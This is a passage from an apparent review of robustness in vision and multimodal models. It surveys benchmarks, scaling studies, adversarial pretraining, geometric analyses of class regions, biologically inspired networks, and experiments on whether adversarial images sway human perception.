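| InternVL3.5 | 8 billion | 89.1% | 31.7 | 8.3% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 billion | 86.6% | 29.4 | 9.0% | 92.0% |
| Molmo2 | 4 billion | 88.5% | 33.1 | 4.5% | 79.2% |
| Molmo2 | 8 billion | 88.4% | 33.9 | 4.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 85.3% | 32.1 | 8.3% | 100% |

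Model size did not predict tolerance. The worst loss for the smallest Qwen model was less than that for any of the other eight models, and the number of severe losses depended more on model family than on parameter count.

The larger Qwen models had almost the same advantage without distortion as they show in the last column. On undistorted images, the largest one answered 9.3% of questions incorrectly and Gemma 3 answered 14.7% incorrectly, so the Qwen model made 63% as many errors. That figure was also 63% under distortion, which means distortion increased both models' errors in about the same proportion.

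This range of sizes is narrow, and the 30-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about models many times larger.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) included some newer commercial models in its tests of blur, low contrast, cropping and rotations of up to 20 degrees. Distortion lowered average accuracy on chemistry questions from 85.1% to 84.0% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, and from 58.5% to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. At face value, the small open model is far more tolerant of distortion.

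There are good reasons to doubt that comparison. Most of the scores are consistent with a test of only 94 questions, so InternVL's loss amounts to about one question. On a second set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with the complete pictures and 13.6% with parts of them cut away. Rehman and Shafique say their implementation was not at fault, but a score that rises from zero when the picture is incomplete suggests a problem in collecting or reading the answers.

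### Telling which way up a picture is

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked models to name the rotation. Nearly every model recognised almost perfectly when a picture was upright, and the stronger ones usually recognised when it was upside down. No model could reliably tell a quarter turn to the left from a quarter turn to the right.

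GPT-4o correctly identified the orientation of 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% of those turned by 90 degrees and 19% of those turned by 270 degrees. Its average for the two sideways positions was 44%, below the 50% it would have averaged by recognising that a picture was on its side and guessing the direction. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 5% on upside-down pictures, so the stronger models did better on those. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still confused the two sideways positions.

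People scored above 97% at every rotation on a subset of 50 pictures. The researchers had discarded pictures that at least two of three people misjudged, which raises that figure somewhat.

More training examples did not solve the problem either. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognise rotation, it became much better at upside-down pictures. But whenever it improved on one sideways position, it got worse on the other, and these gains and losses kept reversing as training continued.

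RotBench tests whether a model can identify how a picture has been rotated, which is different from tolerating it. Identifying the rotation requires information about orientation that a perfectly rotation-invariant system would discard, so a model can fail this test and still name every rotated object correctly. The failure matters more for geometric alignment, because a system that confuses clockwise and counterclockwise quarter turns cannot use its own estimate to set a picture upright.

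A partial remedy relies on the models' skill with upright pictures. The system rotates the input by each of the four angles, asks the model how far each copy is rotated, subtracts the added angle from each answer and takes the majority result. This improved the weaker models, but it needs several model calls per picture and a list of the possible rotations. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the tested models, so the scores describe the field in 2025.

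### Reliability at the frontier

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November, provides the newest evidence on leading models. It tests 18 models on 544 text and picture questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. The same five models could solve every group of questions when given several attempts, but they did not do so reliably.

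Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with these questions than with text.

The gap resembles the one between random and worst-case accuracy, but the exam's pictures are not distorted, so it does not measure how well a model tolerates distortion. Its questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it in four tries. A score of 97% on such questions is a considerable achievement. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models improved significantly over the preceding six months.

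Other recent tests of undistorted pictures show larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), whose tasks include counting shapes and separate regions, gives scores of 10.6% for GPT-5.5, 3.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 96.1% for people. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but came behind Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on the same 16% of the 2,876 questions in every run.

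Such shared failures suggest that the models share some gaps in what they learned. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this with an analysis of 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributes 53% of the failures to perception, and on tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. None of these tests measures whether failures under distortion overlap in the same way. If they do, an image that misleads one model would often mislead others, which could help an attacker.

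### Data amount, data quality and model size

To separate the effects of size and data, researchers need many models and one set of distortions. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models whose training collections ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
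- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks;
- changes made with objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs;
- the corruptions in ImageNet-C;
- the artistic versions of objects in ImageNet-R.

The score is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct images that a model mislabels after the change. A tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.16 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.39. But large models usually learn from large collections, so each of these figures includes some of the other's effect. A joint fit gives

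$$\text{success rate} = 137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

in per cent. By this formula, going from the smallest collection to the largest, an increase of about 18,000 times, lowers the rate by only two points. Going from the smallest model to the largest, an increase of about 146 times, lowers it by 27.

Individual models can be far from the fitted line. DINOv2-G has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million selected images. The formula gives an attack success rate of about 20% for a model of that size and training set, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest in the study. SigLIP2 has almost the same number of parameters and was trained on about 155 times as many images, yet it did no better. Swinv2-L, trained on 14 million images, had a measured rate of 16.8%, compared with about 30% from the formula.

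Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success largely to careful selection of its training images. This is plausible, but DINOv2 also learns differently from the other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. More images may still help, despite the small slope for data. Among CLIP models of the same design, attacks almost always succeeded less often against those trained on larger collections.

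Targeted training could partly replace scale. After three passes through ImageNet with half the images masked, a ResNet-50 with only 26 million parameters came about as close to human accuracy on masked images as one of the DINOv2 models did. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in unfamiliar colours. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on noise they had not been trained on.

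The "attacks" in this study were fixed or random changes. The researchers did not search for changes that would harm a particular model, so the results are closer to accuracy under random changes than to worst-case accuracy. The models may also have seen some of these changes in web images, as the LAION-C study found for ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend testing whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

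### Adversarial pretraining for multimodal models

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used gradient attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers and a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the answer. The researchers swapped in different encoders, retrained the system around each one, and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

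The captioning score in the table is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question columns give accuracy.

| Vision encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE: CLIP with later adversarial training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
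| ViT-B/16: adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L: adversarial pretraining on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the whole system | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Standard CLIP was trained on a huge collection of images and still lost almost all of its performance under attack. Ordinary training on more images evidently did not make it resistant to patterns chosen by an attacker, and the language model could not compensate for the resulting errors.

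Large-scale adversarial pretraining improved on FARE by 28 points in captioning and 11.7 percentage points in question answering. The two encoders are the same size, so size cannot explain the gain. Using a larger encoder with the same kind of pretraining raised the captioning score under attack only from 41.6 to 44.2.

Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text together is the critical factor, and that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is thin because the encoder trained without text was also smaller and learned from far fewer images. Any of these three differences could explain its poor result. A fairer comparison would use an encoder adversarially pretrained on billions of images without captions.

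The order of training also mattered. Adversarial training of an entire LLaVA model with the standard CLIP encoder lowered its captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left its score under attack at zero. The same procedure helped when the encoder already resisted attacks, but the attack still more than halved that system's captioning score.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. The results show that the right pretraining can make such a system much more tolerant, but not how today's largest models would perform under the same attack.

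### A forecast for adversarial training

If training against attacks is what helps, the remaining hope for scale is to do much more of it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, attacking every training image in ten gradient steps, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

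$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but the last term, $E$, remains. Better synthetic images lower $E$, so image quality affects the final limit as well as the speed of progress.

The quality of the synthetic images also affects how best to use extra computation. According to the fit, with poor images and ten times the computation, the network should be about 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With good images, the network should be 3.6 times larger and the dataset 2.7 times larger, because additional images are then more useful.

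According to the fit, accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, about the level estimated for people. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The study's best network needed more than $10^{21}$ and reached 74%, three points above the previous record. Gaining the remaining 16 points would therefore require up to a billion times as much computation, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

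The forecast is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the measurements, and it assumes that training methods stay much the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that better algorithms and network designs are needed, since scaling the existing ones would be too expensive. They also argue that the test needs to change, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

Their network still leads the CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench. This fits a forecast of slow progress but is weak evidence for it, because the list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Adversarial pretraining has moved to web-scale datasets, as in the encoders that Malik and colleagues used, and nobody has fitted a comparable formula to those systems.

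Measurements of worst-case accuracy are missing for the frontier models of late 2026. Outside researchers could already test rotations, shifts and blur on a fine grid, because they need only the model's answers, though they would need many queries per picture. Searching for the worst pixel pattern works best with the gradient, which companies do not provide when they keep a model's parameters private. Those companies could run the search themselves and publish the results for several sizes of the same model, trained in the same way.

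## Is human vision the right standard?

The correct label for a picture depends partly on what people think it shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a photograph with an added pattern no longer shows any real scene, so nothing outside the picture can settle what it contains. They use the label that people gave the original photograph and assume that a small pattern leaves it correct.

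Any allowed set therefore depends on the assumption that people would give every image in it the same label. Where that assumption is false, the test penalises a classifier for answering correctly, as happened with the edited MNIST digits that people read as a different number.

Human judgement is therefore an unavoidable source of labels, but whether a machine should also process images as people do is a separate question. The main argument for copying human vision is that it already works. Elsayed and colleagues note that engineers expected object recognition to be possible long before they achieved it, because the brain does it. Similarly, if people resist a kind of attack, some mechanism for resisting it must exist.

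### How many images count as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli argue that networks are easy to attack because they accept far too many images. They consider the set of all images that a network gives a certain label, say "cat", with a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they start with random noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient towards the label, much as an attack would, until the label's probability passes 90%.

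They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in three directions have a ratio of 3. If the variances are 98, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

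For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of a single class, it was about 10, though a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20. CLIP's categories had a ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 at full resolution. The result was similar for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters, and the samples for both looked like noise.

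### From dimension to margin

A category that extends in more directions should be closer to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise by treating the category as a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^2$$

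where $R$ is the typical length of its half-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. With 20 dimensions out of 3,072, the first term is 509, but with 3,060 it is only 2. The second term covers images that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions it does occupy.

Because of that term, size matters as much as dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its average squared distance from a random image is still about 468. In the researchers' example, which uses much longer axes, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, so the distance falls from about 22 to 7. A distance of 7 is still four times the length of the longest pattern that a limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The model explains why high dimension can bring a category closer, but not why the margins of real networks are so short.

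The researchers also tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that scored higher under AutoAttack had lower-dimensional categories, and random noise had to change more to enter them. The most tolerant networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network that scored 71%, samples from the three classes with the lowest ratios (80 to 140) were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. A network that scored 43% produced only noise, with ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000.

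### Testing the inference

The comparison with people uses only photographs, but people also recognise cats in cartoons, negatives and pictures covered in noise. Nobody has sampled the full range of images that people would call a cat. Doing so by the same method would mean changing random noise step by step until a person called it a cat.

The starting point of the search may also affect the result. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072 because every value varies independently. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the search stops close to where it began, and the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. Had the searches started from photographs of other classes, the samples from such a network would probably have had about as few dimensions as photographs do. The measured dimension is therefore partly another measure of how close noise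 is to the decision boundary, so a correlation between the two is expected.

The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Attack-tolerant networks typically give the correct label of a CIFAR-10 photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. The tolerant networks therefore reach the threshold only on unusually clear examples, which by itself could make their categories smaller and more distant. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence would be fairer.

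None of this undermines the finding that standard networks confidently label huge numbers of meaningless images. But the correlation does not show that lower dimension causes tolerance, because adversarial training might produce both. Researchers could settle this by training networks to have lower-dimensional categories without showing them any attacks, then testing them with AutoAttack.

### A model of visual cortex in front of a network

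Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to copy human vision more directly in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They began with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques, the first area of the cortex to process images. Across 30 networks, those whose internal responses better predicted the recordings were also more accurate under very weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

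They then replaced the first layers of ResNet-50 with a fixed model of this area. The model has three stages: striped filters whose sizes and orientations match measurements from primates, two kinds of simulated cell, and random noise that grows with each cell's response, as in real neurons. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet as usual.

| Network | Undistorted | Weak attacks | ImageNet-C corruptions |
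|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With cortex model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Training on noise and altered textures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The cortex model was nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained model, and lost much less accuracy on undistorted images. But the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual RobustBench limit for ImageNet, or were similarly small under other norms. Stronger attacks eventually reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

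Much of the gain also depended on the noise. A version trained without it scored about 20% under attack, only four points above the standard network. The versions with and without noise predicted the macaque recordings about equally well, so a closer match to the cortex cannot explain the difference. Over half the gain remained when Dapello and colleagues trained with noise and switched it off for the test, so the noise did more than obstruct the attack.

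### Straight paths through video

Another way to compare machines with people is to follow their responses to a moving scene. Let $x_t$ be the list of numbers that represents frame $t$ of a video, either its pixels or a layer's output. The change between frames is $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$, and the curvature is the angle between successive changes:

$$c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

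Suppose a white dot crosses a black screen one pixel per frame. Each new frame turns one pixel off and the next one on, so successive changes have a dot product of −1 and lengths of $\sqrt2$. The angle between them is therefore 120 degrees, even though the dot moves steadily. In a representation that recorded only the dot's position, the angle would be zero. In 2019 Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixels, which may help people predict what comes next.

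*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured curvature in a range of networks. Ordinary recognition networks made the videos more curved than they were in pixels, while most adversarially trained networks made them straighter. Of the two ResNet-50 networks compared, the adversarially trained one also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame.

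Networks that did well on corrupted images did not straighten videos as the adversarially trained ones did, and neither did networks that used blurring to reduce sensitivity to shifts. A network with Dapello and colleagues' cortex model straightened videos only as far as the noise stage, and then the curvature rose well above that of the pixels. Removing the noise reduced this rise but did not eliminate it.

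Adversarial training, which has no counterpart in biology, reproduced the straightness found in human vision, while a network that includes a model of the cortex lost it in its later layers. Straightness is not always useful. Networks that outline objects have to change their output as the objects move, and adversarial training hardly straightened that output.

### Where tolerant networks and people disagree

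Reznik and colleagues tested whether tolerance of attacks makes a network categorise images as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two at a time, and searched for images that one would confidently label a lion, for example, and the other a race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so the 1,008 resulting images contained object-like forms instead of noise. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

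| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made with them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks, on images made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other attack-tolerant networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | about 86% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. The two networks paired for each image always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. But individual networks could still have scored above or below that. In a simulation, a network whose probabilities matched people's scored about 86%. None of the four real networks stood out, even on images where all ten people agreed.

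The 17 other networks are better evidence, because the researchers did not use them to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, the networks were a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not tend to agree with people more often.

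This is consistent with the networks' scores on RobustBench, because adversarial training controls the labels only within a small distance of each training photograph, and these images were not restricted to such distances. A network can give a photograph of a lion the same label after every small change and still have a boundary between lions and race cars that makes no sense to people.

### Comparing mistakes at equal difficulty

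Agreement on errors is hard to compare across distortions, because a blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5 may differ greatly in difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore ordered distortions by their effect on people. They used existing results for 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people per combination. Each combination's score is

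$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $\bar l$ is people's average accuracy on a logarithmic scale and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is its spread on undistorted images. The scores fell into four groups, from almost no effect to images so degraded that people could only guess. The researchers left the last group out of their ranking of networks, since guesses reveal nothing about shared perception.

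Researchers measured whether networks and people misclassified the same images, and whether they then gave the same wrong label. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear images. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and for some distortions the overlap between convolutional networks' errors and people's fell almost to zero. Networks trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, matched people's errors well at both levels of distortion. Overall, no network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

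A ranking that pooled all strengths would have hidden this reversal. The study tested older networks such as ResNet, CLIP and BLIP, so it does not show whether the leading models of 2026 make more human-like mistakes.

### Whether adversarial images sway people

One premise of the argument from existence is that people resist these attacks. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur at the edge of human vision, then made patterns that misled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. People saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

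For comparison, the researchers added the same patterns upside down, which made them almost harmless to networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rates differed by 4 to 9 percentage points between the two orientations. In another test, neither label offered was correct, for example when a picture of an aeroplane carried a pattern aimed at "dog". More than half the time, people chose the label that the pattern favoured, so the patterns did more than make the pictures harder to see.

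People usually named the altered objects correctly when they had unlimited time. In an untimed version of the cat and dog test, they made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the comparison images. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that patterns this strong may simply have hidden useful details.

They therefore ran new experiments with weaker patterns, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each. In the most convincing one, people saw two copies of the same photograph, one with a pattern aimed at "cat" and the other with a pattern aimed at "truck". When asked which copy looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck, they picked the matching copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across all pattern sizes.

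At 2/255, people picked it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the researchers had not used that network to make the patterns. People and networks share some of the same sensitivity, but it is far weaker in people and appeared only when the object in the picture did not help answer the question. When asked directly what a single altered picture showed, people made few errors even at 16/255.

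Researchers have also disagreed about more obviously artificial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this success to educated guesses from features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance.

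The effect can be much larger when the patterns come from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that these patterns could strongly change which object people reported, while patterns of the same size from standard networks left people's answers stable. The changes were small compared with the typical Euclidean distance between two natural photographs, about 130, but some were larger than those in most attack studies, which stay below 3. A later version of the work, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives about 30 as the size at which random noise starts to affect human recognition.

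If people report a different object, the change is no longer a distortion, and a classifier that changes its label to match is right. Random noise would not have revealed these cases. An engineer who checks a set of allowed changes by showing people randomly altered pictures could therefore miss the changes that make the original labels wrong.

These experiments also weaken the argument from existence. No one can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so researchers have to test people with patterns made for networks. For this reason, Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity. A person would not meet RobustBench's entry rules, which require usable gradients and no randomness. People may resist attacks because of the brain's many feedback connections, as Elsayed and colleagues suggest, or they may have weaknesses that patterns made for networks do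 not expose.

### When human-like errors are useful

Checking how closely a model resembles people is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its tolerance with an attack or a certificate. Human performance can also be too low a target, since the best models in the LAION-C trials outperformed people on several distortions.

The value of human-like errors depends on what the person using the system has to do. A driver who must judge when to take over from a camera system benefits if it fails in the conditions where people struggle, such as thick fog, because those failures are easier to anticipate. A radiologist who checks every scan after the machine benefits if it fails on different scans from the ones the radiologist would misread. If each is wrong on 10% of scans and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1%, but if they fail on the same scans, the second reading catches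 none of the machine's errors.
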